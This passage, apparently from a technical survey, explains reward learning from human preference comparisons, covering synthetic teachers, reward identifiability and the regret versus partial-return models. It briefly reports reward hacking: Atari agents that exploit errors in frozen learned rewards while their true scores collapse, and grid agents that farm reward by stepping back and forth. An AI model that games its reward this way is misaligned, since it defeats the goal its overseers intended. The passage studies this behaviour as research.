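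With human answers, the results were more mixed. On Enduro, the learned reward matched the game score well. On Qbert, it missed fine distinctions over 25 steps, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two, but over 1,000 steps it matched the score well. On Breakout and Pong, it did not match the score because the annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. It sometimes rewarded the agent for dropping the ball, since the restart offered an easy hit.

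In Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game, the annotators penalized deaths, which the game score ignores, and the agent became passive. Labelling mistakes also contributed to its poor performance. The annotators got 5 to 10 per cent of their answers wrong, and when Ibarz and colleagues added errors to the oracle's answers at similar rates, performance fell sharply in Montezuma's Revenge but only slightly in most other games.

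Changes to the environment can alter the task, as they did in Seaquest. The player's submarine has to surface for air, but none of the agents learned to do this. The experimenters had replaced the end of the game with a small penalty, and an agent could gain more than it lost by staying underwater and shooting for longer. The agent trained on comparisons scored 500, while one trained on the game's true reward scored 12,400. But on Pong and Private Eye, the agents trained on comparisons beat those trained on the true reward.

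The agents also exploited errors in the learned reward, a problem known as *reward hacking*. Ibarz and colleagues froze the learned rewards from successful runs and trained new agents on them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents collected more and more learned reward while their game scores collapsed. The problem didn't persist when the annotator kept answering during training, because the behaviour soon appeared in the clips and the annotator could rank those clips lower.

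### Synthetic teachers that make mistakes

A perfect oracle is fast and cheap, but it leaves out the inconsistency of human answers. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark around six synthetic teachers. All of them answer from the true reward, and five have one imperfection each:

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the larger partial return |
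| Stochastic | Picks by the logistic rule, with a temperature of 1 |
| Mistake | Gives the oracle's answer but reverses it 10 per cent of the time |
| Skip | Refuses to compare two clips if both earn very little |
| Equal | Reports a tie if the partial returns are close |
| Myopic | Gives later steps more weight than earlier ones |

The Skip teacher's threshold for "very little" and the Equal teacher's threshold for "close" are both a tenth of the reward the current agent earns in an average clip, so they rise as the agent improves.

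The Myopic teacher scores a clip of H steps by a weighted sum of its rewards:

Σ γ^(H−t) · rₜ, with γ = 0.9

The last step has a weight of 1, and each earlier step has 0.9 times the weight of the step after it. In a clip of 50 steps, the last ten carry about 65 per cent of the total weight. This weighting reverses the usual discount, which favours early rewards, and is meant to represent a person who mainly remembers how a clip ended.

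According to *Residual Reward Models* (2025), the Stochastic teacher is unreliable mainly when two clips are close in value, while the Mistake teacher is just as likely to be wrong on easy pairs, which produces labels that no reward function can explain. The 2017 correction assumes that a person answers at random 10 per cent of the time and is therefore wrong 5 per cent of the time, whereas the Mistake teacher is wrong 10 per cent of the time.

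Lee and colleagues tested two learning algorithms on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs for each condition. On the walking tasks, they divided the agent's true return by that of an agent trained on the true reward, so a result of 1 means both agents did equally well. On the robot-arm tasks, they measured how often the agent succeeded.

Both algorithms did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers but often did badly with the Mistake and Stochastic ones. The Stochastic teacher follows the same Bradley–Terry rule that the learning algorithm assumes, so a limited number of noisy answers may not be enough to train a good agent even when the preference model is right. Softening the labels, as in the 2017 correction, helped only marginally with the Mistake teacher.

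On Quadruped, the harder walking task, the Skip and Equal teachers were more useful than the Oracle. This may be because the Oracle has to pick a winner even when two clips are almost equal, and fitting those answers pushes the clips' learned rewards apart. Choosing questions by uncertainty also worked better than choosing them at random on this task, whereas Ibarz and colleagues had found no benefit on Atari.

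These teachers let researchers test one kind of error at a time. However, Lee and colleagues chose the error rates and the discount instead of estimating them from human answers, and they acknowledge that perhaps no single teacher matches how people behave. The teachers also judge by the same true reward that scores the agent, so they can't represent the annotators who wanted to see the ball hit in Pong.

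### How later studies use synthetic teachers

Researchers still use these teachers and adapt them to new kinds of feedback. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts the five imperfect teachers to judge one clip at a time as good or bad. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) starts from human answers and reverses 10, 20 or 40 per cent of them, adding artificial mistakes to any the people had already made.

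Most such tests spread the labelling errors evenly over all pairs. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) made the errors depend on what the clips contained and tested an algorithm designed to detect wrong labels. On a simulated cheetah with 30 per cent of the labels wrong, the agent's average return was 473 when the errors fell at random and 182 when they fell on pairs that the learned reward rated as nearly equal. On a walking robot, the same change raised the return from 363 to 498, although the five runs varied a lot.

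Li and colleagues also used image-interpreting models as teachers. In a task that requires balancing a pole on a cart, the smallest model was wrong on 46 per cent of pairs, barely better than chance. Yet the agent reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of pairs was mislabelled at random. Most of the model's mistakes were on images that looked alike, where a wrong answer does little damage. The error rate is therefore a poor guide to the harm a teacher does unless we also know which pairs it gets wrong.

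Results from synthetic teachers don't always match results from people. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) warns against treating the two as interchangeable, because one of its comparison methods did much worse with a synthetic teacher than with human answers. In *Uni-RLHF* (2024), Yuan, Hao and colleagues criticized earlier benchmarks, including B-Pref, for taking all their answers from hand-written rewards. They collected answers from crowd workers for 30 tasks, and agents trained on these answers were competitive with those trained on the hand-written rewards.

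Even so, the 2017 design is still in use. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, describe synthetic teachers as a common protocol and treat an agent trained on the true reward as an upper bound, although the 2017 agents had already exceeded that bound. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, used the benchmark's reward both to generate ratings and preferences and to score the agents trained on the learned rewards, with five runs per method.

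They also ran a small study with eight people, who rated single clips instead of comparing pairs. Participants often gave different ratings to clips with similar benchmark returns, which the synthetic raters did much less, but agents trained on the human ratings scored only slightly lower than those trained on synthetic ones. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review of work from 2012 to 2024 in which fewer than half of the proposed algorithms had been tested with anyone other than the people who proposed them.

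## Different rewards that produce the same preferences

Mistaken answers, small samples and unstable training all limited the agents' performance in these experiments. Even without these problems, some rewards would be impossible to tell apart, no matter how many times a person who follows the partial return model exactly compared every possible pair of clips. A few of these rewards make opposite behaviours optimal.

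### Identifiability and potential shaping

Knox and colleagues call a preference model *identifiable* if unlimited comparisons would determine the optimal policies of the true reward. In their definition, the model labels every pair of segments of some fixed length infinitely often, and the learner picks any reward function and discount factor that minimize the cross-entropy loss. The model is identifiable if every such choice has the same optimal policies as the true reward and discount factor, whatever the task and the segment length.

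The learner doesn't have to recover the true reward itself, because many rewards share the same optimal policies. Doubling every reward changes nothing, for example. A less obvious change is *potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. Choose a function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, with 0 for any state in which the task has ended. The shaped reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′ is:

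R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the grid has no discounting (γ = 1) and a square's potential is minus its distance from the charger in moves. The potential is −6 at the starting corner and 0 at the charger. A move towards the charger raises the potential by 1, which changes the move's reward from −1 to 0, while a move away lowers the potential by 1, which changes the reward to −2. The shortest route has six moves towards the charger, so its return goes from −6 to 0. The route with a two-move detour has seven moves towards the charger and one away, so its return goes from −8 to −2.

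Both returns rise by 6 because the sum along a route adds and subtracts each intermediate potential once, leaving only the potentials at the two ends. All routes from the corner to the charger therefore gain the same amount, so the best route does not change.

Shaping can change preferences between clips, because clips can start and end anywhere. Under the original reward, three moves towards the charger and three moves away both have a partial return of −3, so the person picks each clip half the time. Under the shaped reward, the partial returns are 0 and −6, and the person picks the clip that moves towards the charger 99.8 per cent of the time. The best behaviour is still the same under both rewards. Reward learning goes wrong when two rewards produce the same preferences but have different best behaviour.

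### When the same answers fit opposite policies

This happens in the earlier choice between a safe 0 and a gamble that is equally likely to lose 10 or win. Noiseless answers are the same whether the win is worth 11 or 9. If the teacher values the win at 11, a learner can settle on 9, fit every answer perfectly and train an agent never to gamble.

Knox and colleagues show that the problem can arise even when the environment has no randomness. Suppose an agent can leave a building through a nearby door, for a reward of −10, or by a side exit two steps away. The side exit is better if each step has a reward of −4, but the nearby door is better if each has a reward of −6. When comparing one-step clips, a person who answers without error prefers either step towards the side exit over leaving by the nearby door, whether the true reward per step is −4 or −6. Two-step clips would distinguish these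 cases, but they could fail if the detour were longer. For any fixed clip length, there are tasks where preferences can't distinguish rewards that favor different routes.

The same difficulty affects language models. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) considers two policies that differ on only two prompts, where each policy gives the better answer to one of them. One prompt might ask for a drug dose and the other for a joke. Noiseless comparisons of answers to the same prompt show which answer is better but not by how much, and the paper proves that no learning method can reliably find the preferred policy from such data.

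Even with noisy answers, adding a constant to every reward can change the best behavior without changing the preferences. Suppose an episode on the grid ends at the charger, so that clips contain only moves. Each move brings −1, so every three-move clip has a partial return of −3. Adding 2 to each reward would make every partial return +3. All clips tie under both rewards, so the person answers at random. But the agent should hurry to the charger under the first reward and never go there under the second.

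Adding a constant c to every reward doesn't change the predicted preference between two clips of equal length, because both partial returns rise by the same amount and the preference model uses only their difference. The shift also leaves the optimal policies unchanged if all episodes have the same number of steps, since every trajectory gains the same total. The same is true in a discounted task that never ends, where the shift is a form of potential shaping. With γ = 0.9, for example, a potential of −20 in every state adds exactly 2 to each reward. In a task that ends, the final state must have a potential of 0, so the shift no longer counts as shaping.

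Knox and colleagues observed this damage with human preferences about a simulated delivery vehicle on a grid. They removed pairs containing a clip in which the task ended before the clip's last step, fitted a reward to the remaining preferences with the partial return model, and computed a policy from it. The policy scored −12.7 on a scale where an optimal policy scores 1 and random movement scores 0. When the reward was fitted to the same preferences with a model based on segment regret, the resulting policy scored 0.999.

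Preferences between one-step clips also don't reveal the discount factor. Even if the preference model includes discounting, the first reward in a clip has a weight of 1, so the partial return of a one-step clip is its reward. Suppose an agent can collect a reward of 1 now or a reward of 2 three steps later. The later reward has a discounted value of 1.46 if γ is 0.9 but only 0.69 if γ is 0.7, and the preferences between one-step clips are the same in both cases.

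Knox and colleagues point out that the best-known applications to language models use one-step segments. If the task ends after one response, there is no later reward to discount. If later replies in a conversation also count, however, the developer must choose the discount factor, because people's answers don't determine it. Knox and colleagues also prove that a preference model based on segment regret is identifiable, with or without noise.

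### The price of learning from noise

With logistic noise, comparisons can in principle show whether the agent should take the gamble, but this depends on how often a person chooses the worse outcome, which is very rare at a temperature of 1. With 100,000 comparisons of each pair and a win of 11, a person would choose the safe outcome over the win about twice and the loss over the safe outcome about five times. The agent should gamble if the person rejects the win less often than the safe outcome, but with counts this small, chance could easily reverse their order.

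Telling the two rewards apart takes many more comparisons if the person sometimes answers at random. If one answer in ten is random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed in 2017, the person rejects the win 5.0015 per cent of the time when its reward is 11 and 5.0111 per cent of the time when its reward is 9. Separating those rates by two standard errors takes about 20 million comparisons of this one pair, whereas the simulated robots in the 2017 paper learned from 700 human answers.

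*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difficulty of telling large reward gaps apart from preferences to the slope of the logistic curve, which flattens as the gap grows. Increasing a gap of 1 by 0.1 changes the preference probability by about 2 percentage points, while increasing a gap of 10 by the same amount changes it by less than 0.0005 points. For language models that learn from comparisons collected during training, all earlier guarantees required a number of comparisons that grew exponentially with the range of rewards.

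Chen and colleagues give an algorithm for which the number grows only polynomially. It does this partly by choosing closer comparisons. When a new response is compared with one from a weak reference model, it wins almost every time, so the result gives little information about how to improve it. Their algorithm periodically replaces the reference model with the latest version of the model being trained.

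Closer comparisons would also help with the gamble if the task had intermediate outcomes. If outcomes were spaced one unit apart from 0 to 11, a thousand comparisons of each neighbouring pair would measure the value of the win with a standard error of about 0.24. But the gamble has no outcomes between safe and win, so the estimate depends on rare contrary answers.

Knox and colleagues tested similar risks with synthetic answers, using ten grids for each set of rewards and 3,000 comparisons for each grid. Each grid had a safe exit worth 50 and at least one risky exit with two equally likely rewards. When the risky rewards were 1,000 or −50, the partial return model never led to a near-optimal policy, with or without noise in the answers. When they were 100 or −1,000, it failed on all ten grids without noise and succeeded on all ten with it. It isn't clear why noise helped in that case, since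 noise almost never reverses an answer when outcomes differ by hundreds. When the risky rewards were 1 or −50, or 100 or −1, the model succeeded with or without noise.

### What each kind of comparison determines

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* works out which changes to the true reward leave a person's answers unchanged. It assumes unlimited answers, a finite environment, a known discount factor below 1 and a reward of 0 after the task ends. A segment can start in any state and have any length. A full trajectory begins in one of the task's starting states and continues forever. A lottery is a probability distribution over full trajectories, which the person judges by its expected return.

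| What the person compares | Changes to the reward that no answer would reveal |
|---|---|
| Segments, with logistic noise | None |
| Full trajectories, with logistic noise | Potential shaping, if all starting states have the same potential |
| Segments, without noise | Always positive scaling; in some environments, any change that keeps the order of the rewards and leaves zeros at zero |
| Full trajectories, without noise | At least the same potential shaping and positive scaling; the complete list is unknown |
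| Lotteries, without noise | The same potential shaping and positive scaling |

In every row, the rewards for steps that can never occur also remain unknown.

The result for noisy segments avoids the constant-shift problem because its proof compares a single step with an empty segment. An empty segment has a return of 0, so the log-odds of the answer give the step's reward directly once the temperature is known. But nobody can watch an empty clip, and experimenters usually show clips of equal length. The paper leaves open what happens when segments have a minimum or maximum length. It also warns that the results for noisy comparisons depend heavily on the exact form of the noise, because many other kinds of error would not reveal the size of rewards.

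Noiseless comparisons between segments narrow down the reward more in some environments than in others, because only some environments contain informative ties. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a person is indifferent between one step worth 1.9 and two steps worth 1 each. Only scaling both rewards by the same factor preserves that tie, so the person's answers fix the ratio between them. The gamble contains no such ties, and any positive reward for winning and negative reward for losing fit the answers.

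### Which ambiguity is harmless

Potential shaping and positive scaling do not change which policies are optimal in the same environment. The noisy comparisons in the table and the lotteries are therefore sufficient for finding an optimal policy there. Noiseless comparisons of segments or full trajectories are not always sufficient, as the gamble shows.

Shaping does matter for predicting people's preferences. A reward learned from full trajectories may differ from the true one by shaping, and it could then predict that nearly everyone will prefer one clip to another when people are actually indifferent between them, as in the grid example.

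Training often stops short of an optimal policy, so it matters how the learned reward ranks imperfect policies. Two rewards rank all policies the same way exactly when they differ only by some combination of potential shaping, positive scaling and *S′-redistribution*, which moves reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's average reward. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) uses this theorem to design a distance between rewards that ignores all three kinds of difference.

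S′-redistribution is harmless only while the odds of each outcome stay the same. Suppose a gamble pays 11 or −10 under the true reward and 1 or 0 under the learned one. At even odds, both average 0.5. If the chance of winning falls to 40 per cent, the true average is −1.6 but the learned average is 0.4, so the agent keeps gambling when it should stop. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* proves that if the data don't resolve this ambiguity, the learned average can take any value for actions whose odds have changed.

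Demonstrations leave this ambiguity because they show only which actions the expert chooses. Noisy comparisons avoid it, since the win and the loss appear in separate clips. S′-redistribution can't occur if the reward depends only on the state and action. Even then, expert behaviour determines the reward only up to potential shaping, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains. If the environment changes, for example because someone removes a wall, the robot can make moves that no clip showed, and the reward learned from comparisons is a guess for those moves.

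### Remedies

Adding a constant to the reward is harmless when every episode has the same length. Christiano and colleagues fixed the episode length for another reason. They also normalized the learned reward to a mean of zero, because people's answers don't determine its mean.

Normalization alone is risky in tasks that end. On the grid where the episode ends at the charger, all moves have the same reward, so normalizing to a mean of zero gives every move a reward of 0. The agent then has no reason to go to the charger. Knox and colleagues note that papers using normalization and similar methods don't discuss what those choices assume about the task.

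Knox and colleagues' own remedy for the constant shift is to set the reward after a task ends to 0 and include clips in which the task ends early. A person might compare a clip of two moves and a rest at the charger with a clip of three moves elsewhere. If they prefer the first, a move is worth less than 0. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that such pairs help with this shift on the same kind of delivery grid. Knox and colleagues consider the remedy imperfect because people may not value the time after the end at 0. For example, a robot that finishes early might be free to do another useful job.

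For the gamble, the person can compare lotteries instead of outcomes. Someone who judges by expected return will choose an even chance of winning or losing over the safe 0 if the win is worth 11, but not if it is worth 9. A single noiseless answer therefore distinguishes the two rewards. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed the economic theory behind this in the 1940s, deriving numerical utilities from choices between lotteries. The method also assumes that people understand the odds and weigh outcomes by their probabilities.

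Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, add comparisons between whole policies, which are lotteries of this kind. When no more answers are available, they consider every reward that fits the existing answers and choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss. Most methods instead pick an arbitrary reward that fits and treat it as the true one.

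Suppose losing the gamble is known to give a reward of -10, and winning is known to give a reward between 0 and 12. An agent that always plays safe has a policy regret of at most 1 per attempt, which occurs when winning gives 12. An agent that always gambles can have a policy regret of 5, which occurs when winning gives 0. Gambling one time in six limits the policy regret to 0.83 in either case.

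Measuring the loss also shows which ambiguities are worth resolving with further questions. An agent that mistakes a win worth 11 for one worth 9 loses only 0.5 per attempt. On the grid, an agent that mistakes −1 per move for +1 never goes to the charger, and its losses grow for as long as it runs.

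## The delivery task: do people judge by reward or by regret?

Even when a person follows the partial return model exactly, their comparisons can leave the best behaviour undetermined. Knox and colleagues also doubted that people follow the model. They proposed that people judge a clip by how good the agent's decisions were, and tested this on people they had taught the true reward.

### Segment regret

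Suppose a robot on a large floor is five moves from its charger, and each move gives a reward of −1. In one clip it makes two moves towards the charger, and in another it makes two moves away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial return model predicts that people will pick each clip half the time. Most people would presumably pick the first clip.

The clips differ in where the robot ends up. The *value* of a state, V*(s), is the expected return from that state if the agent acts optimally. Here the value is minus the number of moves to the charger. Both clips start at a value of −5, but the approaching robot ends at −3 and the retreating robot at −7.

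If the environment has no randomness, the regret of a single step is the value lost by taking it:

V*(sₜ) − [rₜ + V*(sₜ₊₁)]

*Segment regret* is the sum of these losses over the clip. The sum adds and subtracts each intermediate value once, which leaves only the values at the two ends:

regret(σ) = V*(start) − [partial return + V*(end)]

The approaching clip has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The retreating clip has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4, because the robot has wasted two moves and needs two more to undo them. A clip with only optimal actions has a regret of 0, and any mistake makes the regret positive.

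The regret preference model puts these numbers into the usual logistic rule, with the order reversed because less regret is better:

P(σ¹ ≻ σ²) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret(σ²) − regret(σ¹))))

For a difference of 4, the probability of picking the approaching clip is 0.98.

The two models can also favour opposite clips. Knox and colleagues describe one clip of a car speeding towards a brick wall, which stops just before the crash, and another of a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The speeding car has lost nothing yet, so its clip has the higher partial return, but the scraped car's clip has the lower regret. The models agree whenever the task has no randomness and both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the task. The starting values are then equal and the final values are 0, so only the partial returns differ.

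When chance affects the outcome, the formula above mixes the quality of a decision with luck. For example, suppose the choice is between a safe 0 and an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10. Gambling is optimal because its expected return is 0.5, so the value of the starting state is also 0.5. But under the formula, a gamble that loses has a regret of 10.5, while playing safe has a regret of only 0.5.

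Knox and colleagues therefore replace the actual outcome of each step with the expected one. If Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, then segment regret is:

regret(σ) = Σ [V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)]

Gambling now has a regret of 0 whether it wins or loses, and playing safe still has a regret of 0.5. A person who follows this model picks a losing gamble over the safe option 62 per cent of the time. Without randomness, the two formulas give the same result.

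### Why regret identifies the best policies

Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model is identifiable for any task, clip length and discount factor, which the partial return model is not. The proof requires only that a person picks the clip with less regret more than half the time, and picks each clip equally often if their regrets are equal. It has four steps:

1. A learned reward that fits unlimited comparisons perfectly gives the same choice probabilities as the true reward for every pair of clips.
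2. Those probabilities rank the clips by regret, so the two rewards produce the same ranking.
3. The clips at the top of the ranking have a regret of 0, and they are exactly the clips that contain only optimal actions.
4. Every optimal action appears in at least one of these clips. The two rewards therefore have the same optimal actions in every state, and the same optimal policies.

The proof works with or without noise because it doesn't infer the size of a reward from the rate of contrary answers. In the gamble, a single noiseless comparison between gambling and playing safe shows whether the win is worth more than 10. If adding a constant to every reward changes the best actions, it now also changes the ranking of the clips, so it can be detected.

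A person who judges by regret, though, has already done much of the work by figuring out which actions are best, and their answers pass that knowledge on to the program. The theorem doesn't show that people can judge this way or that they try to.

### Teaching people a reward in dollars

To test the two models on people, Knox and colleagues needed to know the true reward behind people's answers. So they taught a reward to workers recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In the instructions, the researchers stated the reward in US dollars and described the goal as the best financial outcome for a delivery van.

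The van moved one square at a time on a 10 by 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50, and either ended the episode. Each move cost $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick. A square could also hold a coin, which added $1, or a roadblock, which subtracted $1. Coins stayed in place after the van collected them, but at best they cancelled the cost of the move, so the van couldn't profit by collecting the same one repeatedly.

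Participants learned the rules by driving the van on practice maps, each of which taught one or two rules. They then drove two episodes on the map used in the comparisons. After that, each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips and could also answer "same" or "can't tell".

The researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers. They also removed participants who scored poorly on a test of the rules or who preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. Hitting a sheep is a very bad outcome under both preference models, so removing these participants probably doesn't favour either model. The final dataset contains 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

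The preferences came from people who had just learned the true reward. This makes the comparison cleaner than the 2017 comparison on Ant, where the contractors' instructions differed from the reward used to score the agent. It still depends on whether the participants adopted the van's profit as their own standard.

### What the answers show

One test checked whether state values affected people's choices beyond the effect of partial return. Among pairs in which the first clip earned $1 less than the second, people picked the first clip more often the more its state value had improved from start to end, compared with the other clip. The partial return model predicts that they would pick it equally often in all these pairs. The rank correlation was at least 0.3, both for these pairs and for pairs with a $2 difference. Only these two differences had enough informative pairs for the test.

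Another test measured how well each model predicted the answers when given the true reward. The researchers split the answers into ten parts and predicted each part after fitting the scale of the reward, which acts as a temperature, to the other nine. They measured the average cross-entropy loss:

| Preference model | Loss on human answers |
|---|---|
| Uninformed (always 0.5) | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
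| Regret | 0.57 |

The regret model predicts better, but neither model predicts very well. A model would get a loss of 0.62 by giving each answer people gave a probability of 0.54, and a loss of 0.57 corresponds to a probability of 0.57. Some of the loss is unavoidable, since each "same" answer adds at least 0.69 under any model of this kind.

The results are good evidence that people consider more than the rewards inside a clip, but weaker evidence that they estimate regret. Someone who just likes to see the van heading for its destination would give many of the same answers. Either explanation also fits the human judge in the maze studied by Kim and colleagues, who considered the direction the robot was heading.

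### Learning rewards from the answers

Knox and colleagues next fitted a reward with each preference model and scored each reward with the rollout method. On a small grid, a program can directly compute a nearly optimal policy for any reward, so a low score is much easier to interpret than in the Atari experiments, where the learning algorithm might also have caused it.

Returns on different maps aren't comparable, so the researchers used a *normalized return*. If J(π) is the average true return of a policy from a random starting square, the normalized return is:

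(J(π) − J(random)) / (J(optimal) − J(random))

An optimal policy scores 1 and a policy that moves at random scores 0. If random movement averages −20 and the best policy averages 40, a policy that averages 34 scores 54 / 60 = 0.9. Knox and colleagues counted scores above 0.9 as near-optimal.

The first experiment used synthetic answers on 100 random delivery maps, with clips of three random moves. Each preference model generated answers from the true reward, and the program then fitted a reward to those answers using the same model. The regret model led to near-optimal policies more often at every dataset size, with and without noise. The difference in normalized return was statistically significant in 86 per cent of the comparisons. This experiment shows how much a learner could gain if people followed each model exactly, but it gives no evidence about which one they follow.

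The researchers divided the 1,812 human preferences at random into equal parts and fitted a reward to each part with each model. The regret model produced near-optimal policies more often when each part had about 18 to 90 preferences. With about 180 or more, both models always did, though the regret model's policies had slightly higher returns in all but three of these larger parts.

So on this map, the choice of preference model mattered mainly when there were few answers. The reward had only six unknown weights, one for each feature of the map, and a few hundred answers were enough to estimate them under either model. The researchers had also collected a second batch of pairs, in which one clip ended early, solely to improve the partial return model's performance.

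### Objections to the regret model

The regret model assumes that people can tell optimal actions from suboptimal ones. Knox and colleagues compare this to the common assumption in imitation learning that people can demonstrate a task nearly optimally, and they expect it to hold less well for people with less expertise. The delivery map makes the assumption somewhat harder to meet, because they designed it so that bad behaviour is easy to spot but the best route is hard to find from most squares. Even so, judging routes on a street map is much easier than judging the joint movements of a four-legged robot.

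*SP3O* also argues that a person can estimate regret only by knowing the best available policy, which requires knowing how the environment would respond to actions that the clips may never show. People may not know this in a complicated environment.

The model also assumes that people ignore luck. It predicts that they prefer a sound decision with a bad outcome to a poor decision with a good one, such as buying a lottery ticket that wins. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and how the question is presented. The delivery map had no randomness, so the experiment couldn't test this.

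Regret also takes a lot of computation. A clip's partial return depends only on the rewards of its own steps, but its regret depends on optimal values, which change every time the program adjusts the learned reward. Computing regret exactly would require solving the whole task again after each adjustment.

Knox and colleagues approximated the optimal value under a candidate reward using a set of policies computed in advance. For each policy, they recorded how much of each feature, such as coins or brick squares, it would encounter from each square. They multiplied these amounts by the candidate reward's weights and added the results to get the policy's value. They used the highest value as their estimate of the optimal value.

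This works only if the reward is a weighted sum of known features and the set contains suitable policies. The method was slower than fitting partial returns. Its loss was also unstable, so the researchers kept the reward with the lowest loss during fitting. They note that inverse reinforcement learning also began with a method that had to solve the task repeatedly, and that later work made great progress in reducing the computation required.

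### When regret is mistaken for reward

If people judge by regret, most reward learning since 2017 has used the wrong preference model, yet it has trained many capable agents. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for this success.

The *optimal advantage* of an action is A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s). It is 0 for an optimal action and negative for any other, and the regret of a clip is minus the sum of its optimal advantages. Both preference models therefore add up one number per step, the reward in one model and the optimal advantage in the other, and put the totals into the logistic rule. If a program fits the 2017 formula to answers based on regret, its "learned reward" is an estimate of the optimal advantage.

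With a perfect estimate, the mistake does little harm. On the grid where each move has a reward of −1, a move towards the charger has an advantage of 0 and a move away has an advantage of −2. These are the rewards that potential shaping produced earlier from the distance to the charger, so the best route stays the same. In every state the best action has the highest reward, 0, so an agent can find it without looking ahead, and the discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal.

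Such a reward should also be easy to learn from. In a test on 100 small grids, Knox and colleagues fitted the advantage to 100,000 synthetic answers based on regret, then used it as a reward. A standard learning algorithm improved faster with this reward than with the true one. The same effect might help explain why, in 2017, Ant performed better when trained on human answers than on the oracle's. It can't explain why training on 1,400 oracle answers worked slightly better than training on the true reward, because those answers were based on partial return.

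Errors in the estimate can do more damage, especially in tasks that end. The answers don't reveal a constant added to every step, so the estimate might give 1.5 for a move towards the charger and −0.5 for a move away. An agent can then gain 1 on every round trip by stepping back and forth, without ever reaching the charger. An agent that picks the action with the highest number in each state still goes straight to the charger.

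Knox and colleagues compared these two uses of the estimate in 1,080 runs on 90 small grids, again with synthetic answers. Performance differed in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, they could predict which use would do better from whether the task should end and whether the most rewarding loop had a positive or negative total.

Across 30 grids, the earlier remedy of including clips that continue past the end of the task moved the highest estimate in each state closer to 0, but not all the way. The learned reward can still lead an agent to seek or avoid the end of a task for no good reason, so the researchers warn against taking their results as a defence of the partial return model.

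They apply the same argument to language models such as ChatGPT, DeepMind's Sparrow and Llama 2. Developers fit a reward to comparisons of single responses, then train the model to maximize the reward of each response as if nothing followed it. This sets the discount factor to 0, although the comparisons don't determine its value. This is hard to justify in a conversation with several turns.

If people compare responses by regret, the fitted number is a response's optimal advantage, which already takes later turns into account. Picking the response with the highest number is then correct for any discount factor. The code is the same under both interpretations, so we can't tell from the success of these models which one is right. The methods would differ if developers wanted a reward for planning over whole conversations. A regret-based method would then have to estimate optimal values for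 a language model, which nobody yet knows how to do without a lot of compute.

### Changing how people answer

Researchers can try to make people's answers fit the preference model instead of changing the model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* describes five experiments that tried this. Participants again learned the true reward before comparing clips, and the researchers tried to change only how participants used it to choose.

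In the simplest experiment, two groups saw numbers next to each clip. One group of 39 people saw the partial return, labelled as a score. The other group of 43 saw the regret, labelled as an opportunity cost, along with the two scores used to calculate it. A control group of 42 saw only the clips. Nobody told the participants to use the numbers. Developers couldn't use this method in practice, because calculating the numbers requires the true reward.

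The next experiment trained each group to calculate either reward or regret themselves, with ten people per group and 50 pairs each. Participants practised on 18 pairs from other maps and received feedback on the last 12. The comparison question then named the quantity, asking which path had the highest "score so far" or the highest "biggest possible final score". Because both paths in a pair started from the same square, the one with the highest possible final score also had the least regret.

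A variation with ten people per group kept this training but took the comparisons from a different game. Participants learned the rules of a new map, where a spaceship had to reach Earth and moves through asteroid fields carried a larger penalty.

The simplest method changed only the question. Each group had nine people. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" A second group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", meant to encourage judgement by partial return, and a third answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?", meant to encourage judgement by regret.

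The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the choice of a noiseless version of each model, first in the control group and then in the group steered towards that model:

| Method | Match with partial return | Match with regret |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | 48.6 → 75.3 | 55.9 → 75.8 |
| Training, same game | 53.7 → 75.5 | 68.8 → 75.4 |
| Training, new game | 60.0 → 86.3 | 72.9 → 72.6 |
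| Rewording the question | 54.8 → 65.2 | 69.9 → 68.7 |

Showing people the quantity worked for both models, and so did training them in the same game. In the new game and with the reworded question, only the groups steered towards partial return changed significantly.

Nobody steered the control groups' judgements, and in all four experiments their answers matched regret more often than partial return. In the displayed-quantity experiment, everyone had seen the opportunity cost during practice, which may have encouraged them to consider it. But the control groups in the same-game training and rewording experiments had practised with only the running score on screen, and regret still matched about 69 per cent of their answers, while partial return matched about 54 per cent.

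People also seemed to find regret a more sensible standard than partial return. After training in the same game, participants rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The average rating was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for partial return.

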